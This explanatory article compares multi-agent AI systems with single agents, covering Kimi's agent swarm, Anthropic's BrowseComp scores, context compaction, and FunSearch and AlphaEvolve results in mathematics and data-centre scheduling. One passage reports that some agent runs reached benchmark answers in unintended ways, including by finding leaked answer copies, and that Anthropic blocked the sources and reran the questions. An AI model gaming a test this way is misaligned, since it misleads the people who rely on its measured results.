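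The orchestrator also had a limited budget, which the team counted in critical steps. For each stage of a run, the count includes the orchestrator's own steps and those of its slowest worker:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest worker)

If three workers take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 1 + 30 = 31 steps. Dividing the same 52 steps into 17, 17 and 18 reduces the count to 19. The measure therefore rewards the orchestrator for balancing the parts, which directly addresses the problem of the slowest worker. But it leaves out every worker except the slowest, so twenty workers taking 18 steps each would also count as 19, even though they would use about seven times as many tokens as the three. Training an orchestrator on this measure therefore strongly rewards saving time but hardly rewards saving money.

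The training tasks also favoured delegation. The team wrote questions that need many sources or several lines of reasoning, along with long-document analysis and bulk download tasks, all hard for a single agent to finish within the step limit. The prompts never told the model to work in parallel. Accuracy and the number of workers running at once both rose during training. The model did learn for itself whether to delegate, as the team says, but mostly on tasks where delegating was the right choice.

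In a demonstration in the *Kimi K2.5* report, a user asked for a web page summarising 24 hours of video-game footage, in 32 files totalling 40 gigabytes. The orchestrator launched 32 workers, one per video, and told each where to save its analysis. It then read the 32 analyses, chose the best moments, and launched nine more workers to cut short clips. The brief for one of these workers gave the source file, the start and end times, the output location and the form of the command to run, which left little room for misunderstanding.

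### Scores and times with and without workers

The Kimi Team compared the swarm with the same model working alone on three benchmarks. BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web. WideSearch tests the ability to gather large tables of information, and its score combines the share of required items an answer includes with the share of its items that are correct. The third is Moonshot's own collection of large jobs, such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words.

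| Benchmark | One agent | One agent that clears its history | Orchestrator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

Using workers raised the BrowseComp score by 17.8 points, from 60.6 for a single agent to 78.4. But the team counted every question that overflowed the single agent's window of 256,000 tokens as a failure. When the agent could instead discard its history on reaching a limit and continue, it scored 74.9. This crude method gave a single agent about four-fifths of the gain, leaving the workers 3.5 points ahead. BrowseComp scores also come from a single run, so a difference that small is less certain. The WideSearch gain of 6.3 points might also shrink if the single agent could discard its history, but there is no such comparison. The in-house benchmark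 shows a gain of 16.7 points on tasks designed to reward parallel work.

None of these comparisons used equal budgets. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each worker 100, so ten workers had up to 1,000 steps between them. The scores also don't isolate the effect of training, which would require testing the same model with a prompted but untrained orchestrator. Doubleword argues that training helps but the arrangement works with any model that can use tools.

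The time savings look more substantial. On WideSearch, the team set target scores from 30% to 70% and measured how long each system took to reach them. The single agent took three times as long as the swarm to reach 30%, and 4.5 times as long to reach 70%. From the lowest target to the highest, the single agent's time roughly quadrupled. The swarm's rose much less because a larger table mostly means more rows that workers can fill in parallel.

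It is less clear what the 4.5 measures. The technical report calls it execution time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the company's announcement, gives the same range as a reduction in critical steps, which it says cuts wall-clock time by a factor of up to 4.5. Steps and time can differ, since a count of steps leaves out delays. The announcement also mentions an 80% cut in total running time in internal tests, which would be a factor of five, but doesn't describe the workload. The saving seems to be smaller on BrowseComp, where each clue tends to depend on the last. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page, gives a reduction in critical steps of about 40%, or a factor of 1.7, alongside a rise in accuracy from 15.9% to 33.3%. These figures must come from a different set-up from the one in the table.

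*SwarmBench* independently tested different models as orchestrators and found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most workers running at once, as its training would suggest. But Kimi saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer workers. Some of Kimi's additional workers must have been waiting on others, repeating work, or doing things that didn't shorten the job.

### Later versions

Kimi K2.6 followed in April 2026 and raised the swarm's limits from 100 workers and 1,500 steps to 300 workers and 4,000 steps, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*. The swarm's BrowseComp score rose by 7.9 points, from 78.4 to 86.3. This gain doesn't isolate the effect of the swarm, because the underlying model also improved, although Verdent's *Kimi K2.6 Agent Swarm*, a guide from a software vendor, treats it as the one published result that does. The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on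 GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6* gives 83.2 for the model in ordinary use. If that score allowed the agent to clear its history, as the 74.9 for K2.5 did, the single agent improved by 8.3 points, slightly more than the swarm. The advantage of adding workers would then have fallen from 3.5 points to 3.1, even though their maximum number tripled. A single K2.6 agent also beat the K2.5 swarm, so three months of model development raised the score on this benchmark more than adding workers did.

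Moonshot has since released Kimi K3 (in July 2026) and K3.1 Pro. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected K3.1 Pro to become the strongest model with freely downloadable weights. The company still sells the swarm, now with K3 and the same limit of 300 workers. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* warns that it uses significantly more credits than a single agent.

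However, K3 changes the case for dividing work because its context window holds one million tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. On the earlier assumptions, the material on all 65 companies' boards would take 975,000 tokens and just fit. A single agent would still have to make about 325 calls, mostly in sequence, as its window filled up. Workers would finish much sooner and might make fewer mistakes, but a user who could wait would no longer need them just to hold the material.

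## Separating the effect of more agents from the effect of more tokens

Much of the argument over whether workers help by dividing the work or only by using more tokens goes back to a June 2025 analysis by Anthropic. In that analysis, token use accounted for most of the difference between good and bad runs on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark.

### What BrowseComp tests

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test whether an agent can find facts that are hard to locate on the web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote its 1,266 questions, on subjects from entertainment to geography, to be hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify. The writers also confirmed that the models of the time, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, could not solve them.

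An invented question in this style might ask who composed the theme of a television series, given only the decade, a detail of the lead actor's schooling and the town where one episode was filmed. Each clue fits hundreds of programmes, so an agent has to try many candidates, though it can check each one in a few steps. There is nearly always another candidate to try, so an agent can make use of a large token budget. Additional tokens would probably help less with a question that needs careful judgement about a handful of documents.

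### A correlation between tokens and scores

Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. A factor that predicts every score perfectly explains all of it, and a useless factor explains none:

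share explained = 1 − (average squared prediction error) / (variance of the scores)

Suppose the scores in a set of runs have a variance of 200, so a typical score is about 14 points from the mean. If token use explains 80% of the variance, the average squared error is 40, and a typical prediction is off by about 6 points. If three factors explain 95%, a typical prediction is off by about 3 points.

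Anthropic did not publish the runs or report how many there were, what range of budgets they covered, or whether each data point was the score on one question or a set-up's average score. Averages seem more likely. An agent's answer to a single question is either right or wrong, and that depends a lot on how hard the question is, so it would be surprising if token use explained 80% of the variance.

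The percentage also depends on which runs were analyzed. If the budgets differed a hundredfold and the models only slightly, token use would explain most of the variance even if a much better model would have helped a lot. Every search returns text, so an agent that searches more also uses more tokens. The 80% attributed to tokens includes this shared effect, so the remaining 15 points don't measure the importance of tool calls and model choice.

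Even a very strong correlation would not prove that giving an agent more tokens improves its answers. A stronger model may search for longer than a weaker one, but score higher because it is stronger rather than because it used more tokens. Within a single set-up, the correlation may even be negative, because an agent might answer an easy question after five searches and fail a hopeless one after two hundred.

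A proper test keeps the model and the questions fixed and changes only the computation budget. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, concludes that on many benchmarks an agent's measured capability depends heavily on how much computation it can use. It also finds that newer models gain disproportionately from more computation, and that a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first.

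Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a ProgramBench test in which a single agent rebuilt programs over five consecutive sessions. Each session continued from the previous one's code with a fresh context budget of up to a million tokens. The agent's code passed 83% of the hidden tests after the first session and 93% after the fifth. More tokens clearly helped without a second agent, although the fresh contexts may explain some of the gain.

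Anthropic took its BrowseComp analysis as support for dividing work among agents with separate context windows. But the analysis is about token use, and would support a longer run by one agent just as well. Choosing between the two requires evidence of how well one agent performs with the same token budget.

### Nearly four times the budget

Anthropic's 2025 figures show how far apart the budgets were. Willison, who had doubted the value of multi-agent systems until he read the company's post, quotes them as the main drawback: agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The ratio between the two systems is therefore

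15 / 4 = 3.75

If a chat takes 10,000 tokens, a single agent takes about 40,000 and a multi-agent system about 150,000.

Both multiples are averages, and users may well send harder questions to the multi-agent system, so 3.75 is only a rough estimate of the ratio of tokens the two systems would use on the same question. It is near the bottom of the 3-to-10-times range that Anthropic gives elsewhere for equivalent tasks. Anthropic reported a 90.2% advantage for its multi-agent system, but by any of these figures that system used more tokens than the single agent. The difference in cost was smaller than the difference in tokens because the workers ran on the cheaper Sonnet 4.

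How much a single agent would have gained from the same budget is unknown, but the post does compare a larger token budget with a better model. As The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* points out, upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. This is compatible with the 80% figure, since a doubling is a small change if the runs covered a wide range of budgets. Given this result, a builder using an old model should probably upgrade it before adding workers. However, a factor of 3.75 is nearly two doublings, and Anthropic did not report whether the upgrade would also have beaten that.

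### Why one agent can't always use the same tokens

A single agent often can't turn additional tokens into better answers, so a builder can't always get the same results by skipping the orchestrator and giving one agent 3.75 times the token budget.

The most obvious obstacle is the context window. Willison thought the key benefit of Anthropic's design was managing the 200,000-token limit of 2025, because each worker has its own window. Today's windows hold a million tokens, but accuracy still falls as they fill. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on GraphWalks, a benchmark that fills the context with a network of randomly named points. The model has to find the points that are a given number of links from a starting point. Mythos 5 scored 91.1% with 256,000 tokens and 79.4% with a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9% to 68.1%.

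The usual remedy is compaction, in which the system replaces the agent's history with a summary. When Anthropic ran Opus 5 on BrowseComp with a budget of 10 million tokens, the system compacted the history each time it reached 200,000 tokens. If the budget counts each token once, an agent that used all of it would fill its context about 50 times and continue from a summary 49 times. If a useful fact had a 98% chance of surviving each summary, a fact found in the first stretch of the search would have about a 37% chance (0.98^49) of surviving to the last. The agent can save important facts to a file, but only if it recognises their importance at the time.

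An agent may also commit too early to a wrong guess. Each query depends on what the agent has already read, so if its first few searches convince it that the television series was British, it may spend the next hundred in British archives. A larger token budget then lets it search the wrong place more thoroughly. A separate worker that hasn't seen the evidence for a British series has no reason to favour one. Anthropic cites reducing this "path dependency" as a reason to give agents separate context windows.

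Cursor, which makes a code editor, says single agents drift on long jobs because one context has to hold both the overall plan and the details of carrying it out. In its system, planner agents running the strongest models divide the goal into pieces, and workers running faster, cheaper models complete them.

The philosopher Toby Ord agrees that compaction probably lowers a single agent's returns to additional tokens, which could make a group of agents competitive on very long jobs. But he points out that a group has much the same problem. If ten agents each write 900,000 tokens of reasoning, none of them can read the others' work in full without overflowing its own context window, so they have to exchange summaries. That may not be very different from one agent continuing from a summary of its own first million tokens.

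Ord adds that the existing measurements come from fairly short runs. These include the loss from reading other agents' summaries, but not the loss a single agent suffers once it has to compact its context, so they may be too favourable to the single agent on long jobs. He considers the effect real but hard to quantify.

Workers can lose fewer facts to summarisation, because a worker's finding may be summarised only once on its way to the orchestrator, while a single agent's early finding is summarised again at every later compaction. If each summary keeps 98% of such facts, the worker loses 2% of them and the single agent loses 63%. However, a single agent writes its summaries with the whole question in context, while a worker given only its own brief may leave out a detail that would have answered the question.

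Independent sampling also avoids committing early to one approach, because each attempt starts from scratch. The Opus 5 card reports results for Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in which an agent uses office, shopping and web tools. A single attempt succeeded 80.6% of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeded on 87.0% of the tasks. Tripling the attempts could therefore add 6.4 points, provided that there is a way to identify the successful one. This should be easier on BrowseComp than on most benchmarks, because an agent can check a proposed answer against the clues.

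### The same models with and without other agents

BrowseComp scores have risen quickly. At the beginning of 2026, a single Kimi K2.5 agent scored 74.9% when it could clear its history. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard that collects published results, lists GPT-5.5 at 84.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9%. By July, single agents had passed 90%. LLM Reference lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%, and Steel.dev lists Opus 5 at 90.8%.

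Anthropic has published scores for several of its 2026 models with and without other agents. It revised the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, after finding that some runs had reached the answer in unintended ways. R&D World (2026) compiled the figures for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 from their system cards. The Opus 5 system card gives the best team's score and its lead over the best single agent, which implies that the single agent scored 90.5%.

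| Model | One agent | Several agents | Gap in points | Share of one agent's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.73% | 86.57% | 2.8 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 | 33% |

The gap widened until June and then shrank, but this is too little evidence to call a trend. With 1,266 questions and scores near 90%, chance alone could move each gap by about 2 points either way, so the drop from 5.3 to 3.1 points is well within what chance could produce. The design also changed, from an orchestrator with asynchronous workers in the best Mythos 5 system to a team of ten agents that could message one another in the best Opus 5 system.

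These gaps are all far smaller than the 17.8-point gap Moonshot AI reported for Kimi K2.5, but close to the 3.5-point gap that remained once Kimi's single agent could clear its history. The 90.2% improvement from 2025 is a relative figure, so it can't be compared with gaps in points. Judging by the errors they remove, extra agents seem at least as useful on the newer models as on Opus 4.6.

A gap between single-agent and multi-agent scores can also mislead because a system that reads more pages has more chances to come across a published copy of the answers. An improved check flagged 11 such cases in the multi-agent runs of Opus 4.6. Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions, and the system still answered 8 of them correctly. The resulting correction lowered both the single-agent and multi-agent scores by 0.24 points, so leaked answers of the kind the check detects do not explain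 the gap.

Better models still added more than additional agents did. A single agent's score rose by about 7 points in the five months between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, more than additional agents added to any model in the table. A single Opus 5 agent also beats the multi-agent versions of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic saw the same pattern in 2025, when switching to a new Sonnet model improved performance more than doubling the token budget did.

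The Opus 5 results come closer to an equal-budget comparison than the 2025 results did. The single agent could use up to 10 million tokens and each member of a team up to 1 million, so a team of ten had the same total limit as the single agent. Single agents tend to stop early, however, so the two may not have used the same number of tokens. Anthropic's chart shows the cost rising with the number of agents, and the company concludes that teams reach a given score faster but at a higher price. It does not claim that teams score higher for the same money. The most natural reading is that several agents can make good use of tokens that a single agent would leave unused or waste.

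The teams' clearest advantage was speed. Five Opus 5 agents were 5.6 times as fast as the single agent with the 10-million-token budget, and doubling the team to ten raised this only to 5.9 times. Dividing the single agent's work among five agents could make it at most five times as fast, so the five-agent team must also have done less work in total. Anthropic calculated these times from token counts at fixed speeds plus the time spent on tools. This removes the effect of busy servers, but users may see different ratios.

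The speed-up was smaller for Mythos 5, at 2.2 times with three agents and 2.7 times with five or ten. Ord, quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), also gives speed as the main reason to use a group of agents. He regards such groups as another way of using more computation when a model runs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer reports BrowseComp. Its multi-agent tests use ProgramBench, where far more of the work depends on other parts of the same program. Five agents reached a score of 60% in half the time one agent needed, but again used more tokens. An orchestrator that launched its own workers was slower than the five-agent team but ended with the highest score.

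## Evolving a population of programs with an automated evaluator

Agents in a team use many of their tokens on briefs, reports and messages. A system that evolves programs avoids nearly all of this overhead, because its instances share only programs and scores. It can call a model thousands or even millions of times on one problem, and it doesn't matter if nearly all the calls produce useless code. However, a person has to write an evaluator that scores any candidate program quickly and is hard to exploit.

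### How FunSearch works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The models it used are now obsolete, but newer systems follow much the same loop. A person first writes an evaluator and a skeleton, which is a program that is complete except for one short function that makes its key decision. The model rewrites only that function. Fixing the skeleton rules out some good programs, but it also stops the model from wasting attempts on code that already works.

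One test problem was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins as possible. For each item, the skeleton calls the function to give every bin a priority, then puts the item in the bin with the highest one. The function starts as best fit, a textbook rule that picks the bin with the least free space that can still hold the item.

To improve the function, the system draws two earlier versions from its database, favouring those that are short and score well. It puts both in a prompt, labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, and adds the first line of version 2 for the model to complete. Showing two versions worked better than one, and adding more brought diminishing returns.

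The evaluator then runs the whole program with the new function on several inputs and combines the scores, for example by averaging them. It discards programs that crash, exceed the time or memory limit, or produce invalid output. The rest go into the database, where they can appear in later prompts.

If FunSearch kept all its programs in a single database, descendants of the first fairly good program could soon fill it, and every prompt would show variants of the same idea. FunSearch therefore divides the population into islands. Each island starts with the same initial program, and each prompt combines programs from only one island. Every four hours, the system ranks the islands by their best program and empties the worse half. It restarts each empty island with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This gives new ideas some time to develop before they have to compete,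 and limits how many samples are used on islands that have stopped improving.

Within an island, the system groups programs that have identical scores on every input, and picks group i, with overall score sᵢ, with probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(sⱼ / T) over all groups j)

T controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If two groups score 10 and 12, the system chooses the better one 88% of the time when T is 1, but 55% when T is 10. The system lowers T as an island fills up and then resets it, so the search alternates between trying varied programs and refining the best ones.

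A typical run used 15 samplers, which called the model, and 150 evaluators on ordinary processors. They worked asynchronously, so one slow evaluation did not hold up the rest, whereas a slow worker did delay the others in Anthropic's 2025 research system.

### Cap sets

The best-known FunSearch result concerns cap sets. The points in this problem have n coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all equal or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one for a given n.

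With two coordinates, the nine points form a 3×3 grid. The lines are the rows, the columns, the two diagonals, and four broken diagonals that wrap around the grid's edges, such as (0,1), (1,2), (2,0). The four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Their coordinates are all 0 or 1, so three values of the same coordinate can add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are equal, and three points that agree in both coordinates are the same point.

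Five points are too many. A row can hold at most two of them, so the three rows must hold two, two and one. One point, P, is therefore alone in its row. Four lines pass through P, and they cover the whole grid. One of them is P's row, which contains none of the other four points, so those four points must lie on the remaining three lines. At least two of the points must then share a line, and with P they fill it. The largest cap set in two dimensions therefore has four points.

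Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and too many possible sets to try them all. The FunSearch skeleton builds a set greedily by giving every point a priority, then repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The result is always a valid cap set, however bad the priority function is, and the set's size is the score.

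The search began with a function that gave every point the same priority. If the skeleton breaks ties in numerical order, this function already produces the largest possible set on the 3×3 grid. The skeleton adds (0,0) and (0,1), rejects (0,2), adds (1,0) and (1,1), and rejects everything else. In eight dimensions, the same rule selects the 2⁸ = 256 points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. To get a larger set, the function has to put the points in a better order.

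FunSearch evolved a priority function that produces a cap set of 512 points, more than anyone had found before. Pairing every point of the best six-dimensional set with every point of the best two-dimensional one gives 112 × 4 = 448 points, and the previous record came from a more elaborate combination of smaller sets. Nobody had given FunSearch a way of combining sets. The result is easy to check because any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer only has to confirm for each of the 130,816 pairs that the third point is not in the set.

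### A million samples and four successful runs

The FunSearch results took on the order of a million samples from the model. Of 140 runs on the eight-dimensional problem, only four found a set of 512 points, a success rate of 2.9%. At that rate, a builder would need about 24 independent runs for an even chance of at least one success and about 80 for a 90% chance. So a system that evolves its candidates can still depend heavily on independent repetition.

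Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a coding model, because it was faster than models that wrote better code. They found that the results did not depend much on which model they used, as long as it had been trained on enough code. This suggests that the evaluator and the number of samples contributed more than the model's ability did.

Other problems were much easier, including finding lower bounds on the capacity of cap sets, which describes how fast their maximum size grows with the number of dimensions. A cap set of size c in n dimensions shows that the capacity is at least c^(1/n), so four points in two dimensions give 2, and 512 points in eight dimensions give about 2.18. Larger lower bounds come from admissible sets, recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. Every run on this problem improved the known lower bound, and the first result raised it from 2.2180 to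 2.2184.

The researchers then read the winning function and noticed that it handled the 12 coordinates in four groups of three. Rotating the three coordinates within any group left the admissible set unchanged. When they restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, FunSearch could handle 24 dimensions, and the bound rose to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the total improvement came after people read the code. The best known upper bound is 2.756, so the true value is still very uncertain.

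In a bin-packing test with 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. The evolved rule puts an item in a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise chooses a bin with more room, which avoids leaving small gaps that no later item will fill.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in May 2025, keeps the loop of prompt, program, score and database, but removes many of FunSearch's restrictions.

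| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code the model can change | One function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerator chips at once |
| Model samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |
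| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their results and background material |
| Scores | One | One or several |

A user marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change. The model usually proposes a change as a diff, which quotes the lines to remove and gives their replacements. Changing ten lines of a 500-line file this way takes about twenty lines of output. For short programs, or when a fresh start makes more sense, the model can rewrite all of the code.

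The first version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and produced many candidates, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed a better one. Each prompt contained several earlier programs with their scores and outputs, and could also include equations, instructions or whole research papers. The models also suggested instructions for their own prompts, and the system evolved these instructions in a separate database.

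The evaluator tests programs in stages. Each new program first gets a small, quick test, and only those that do well go on to harder ones. If a full test takes an hour, a quick test takes a minute, and one candidate in ten passes the quick test, then testing 1,000 candidates takes about 117 hours instead of 1,000. However, the quick test has to predict results on the full test reasonably well, because it also eliminates any program that does badly at first but would have scored highest on the full test.

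These savings matter because Google DeepMind considers it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. A thousand such candidates would take 100,000 hours. Token counts include none of this time, so comparing evolutionary systems by tokens alone can badly understate the computing they use.

AlphaEvolve can also optimise several scores at once, which often helps even when the user cares about only one of them. This is probably because programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, so the prompts contain a wider range of ideas for the model to use. Results got worse each time the developers removed a feature, such as the detailed prompts or the evolution itself.

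### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The most famous AlphaEvolve result is a faster way to multiply two 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook method for 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

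A 47-multiplication method already existed, but only for arithmetic that uses just 0 and 1. Other methods needed fewer than 49 multiplications for ordinary numbers, but they don't work on blocks, so they can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. The new method does work on blocks. Applied six times, it multiplies two 4,096×4,096 matrices with about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method ((48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88). The benefit is harder to achieve for real numbers, because the method uses complex numbers in intermediate steps and each complex multiplication takes at least three real ones.

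AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by evolving a numerical program that searches for such methods. Finding a method with r multiplications is equivalent to writing a particular three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of r simple terms, so the program looked for such sums from many random starting points. Each program's score depended on the smallest r it reached and the share of starting points that reached it. Without the second part, two programs that both reached 49 would have scored the same even if one did so much more reliably. The evaluator also rounded every entry to a whole or half number, so that a successful method would be exact rather than approximate. The winning program resulted from 15 successive changes.

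The researchers tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known method on 38, improved on it for 14 and fell short on two. One of the two was 6×6 matrices, where it needed 156 multiplications, three more than the record.

Google DeepMind also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the matched constructions are probably already optimal. The improvements vary in size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres so that all of them touch a central sphere of the same size, where the previous record was 592. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős about overlapping sets, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. These percentages are weak evidence about open problems in general, because mathematicians chose most of the problems and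 advised on how to state them for AlphaEvolve.

### Savings in Google's data centres

Google used the same system on its own computing, where the evaluator measured speed or efficiency. One task was assigning jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of processor capacity can't take another job even if it has plenty of memory left, so the memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for ranking the available machines. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job needs, and m is the share of its free memory, the rule gives the machine the score

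−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms favour machines whose free resources match the job's proportions. Suppose a job needs half of machine A's free processor capacity and half of its free memory. Machine A scores −3. If the same job needs half of machine B's free processor capacity but only a tenth of its free memory, B scores −5.8, so the job goes to A. Placing it on B would have left a lot of memory with little processor capacity to use it.

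The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Before adopting the rule, the engineers tested it on recent workloads not used to develop it. In use, it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A bad rule could have wasted resources but could not have put a job on a machine unable to run it, because the scheduler ranks only suitable machines.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini by 23% on average, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine accounted for only about 5% of training time. Optimizing the routine took days instead of the months engineers had previously needed. AlphaEvolve also made a version of the attention calculation, a central part of language models, 32% faster. The evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed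 that the final version was correct for every possible input.

Google Cloud now offers the system to businesses and suggests uses such as molecular simulation and logistics.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, including some whose answers mathematicians already knew. It reproduced the best known result on most of them and improved on several. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

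Most of the runs used what the researchers call search mode, in which each evolved program is itself a search procedure. The program receives the best mathematical object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. Its score is that of the best object it finds. A model call is slow and expensive compared with testing one object, so a system that gets one object from each call can test relatively few. In search mode, a single call can lead to tests of millions of objects, so much of the work is ordinary computation without a language model. Programs from early in a run tend to make large changes to the object, while later ones tend to fine-tune it.

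| Quantity | Best bound before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve's best in the study | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | higher |
| Autocorrelation peak, non-negative functions | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | lower |
| Autocorrelation peak, negative values allowed | 1.4993 | 1.4688 | lower |
| Flatness of an autocorrelation | 0.88922 | 0.961 | higher |
| Difference bases | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | lower |

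An autocorrelation measures how much a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and the bound is the square of the set's size, divided by n. The earlier record was a set of 128 numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to 6,166, which gives 128² / 6,166 = 2.6571.

A second mode, called the generalizer, looks for one program that works at every size. The evaluator scores it on many sizes, so a trick that works for only one of them doesn't help much. It produced new Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction and should be as small as possible. In three dimensions, for any prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the construction needs at most

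p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 13, this is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. Two other Google systems completed the work. Deep Think derived the formula and a proof, and AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean code. AlphaEvolve also found constructions in four and five dimensions, but their proofs were too hard for AlphaProof and the mathematicians checked them by hand. All these improvements affect only the smaller terms of the formulas.

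In one case, AlphaEvolve exposed a mistake by the researchers. They believed they knew exactly which values satisfied an inequality about polynomials and used AlphaEvolve to confirm this. Its examples did not rule out some of the values they expected to exclude, because they had overlooked the requirement that the roots add to zero. They proposed two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

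Human advice made a large difference. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record for difference bases until the researchers gave it code for a known family of such sets. On another problem, it found much better constructions once told in the prompt that a better size was possible. Experts in a problem's field consistently got better results than other users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of mathematicians working with the system, reports that the way people naturally state a problem often doesn't lead AlphaEvolve to a good solution.

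The choice of model mattered less than one might expect. On one autocorrelation problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost 15 to 30 times less per token, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Using only strong models was sometimes worse than including a cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model's ideas were more varied. Running more threads in parallel found good results sooner but took more model calls in total.

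AlphaEvolve also fell short on some problems. For an inequality whose best constant is known to be 1.5675, it reached only 1.5080 on its own and about 1.533 with hints. It found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures, but this is weak evidence either way, since the conjectures may be true. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that standard ideas could have produced with enough time and effort, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

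### Records that did not last

Some of AlphaEvolve's first records were soon beaten. In May 2025, it had raised the flatness bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two mathematicians, Boyer and Li, then reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust a solution in the direction that improves it fastest. The AlphaEvolve team ran their experiment for longer, and after a few hours the system also started using gradient-based methods. It eventually reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps. The original record had been low mainly because the system had run so briefly. AlphaEvolve also improved the first autocorrelation bound in the table, lowering it from the 1.5053 announced in May to 1.5032, after the researchers told it about a known numerical method. This method picks a promising direction in which to change the function and then moves the best distance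 along it.

Earlier work had already beaten another of the announced improvements. Google DeepMind listed a bound of 0.3521, improved from 0.3523, for an uncertainty principle, which limits how concentrated a function and its frequencies can both be. But Georgiev and colleagues cite earlier work that had reached 0.32831, and an unpublished result of 0.3102. Their best attempt with AlphaEvolve reached 0.321591. An evaluator can check whether a result is valid, but somebody still has to search the literature to find out whether it is new.

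*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that much simpler methods can compete with such systems.

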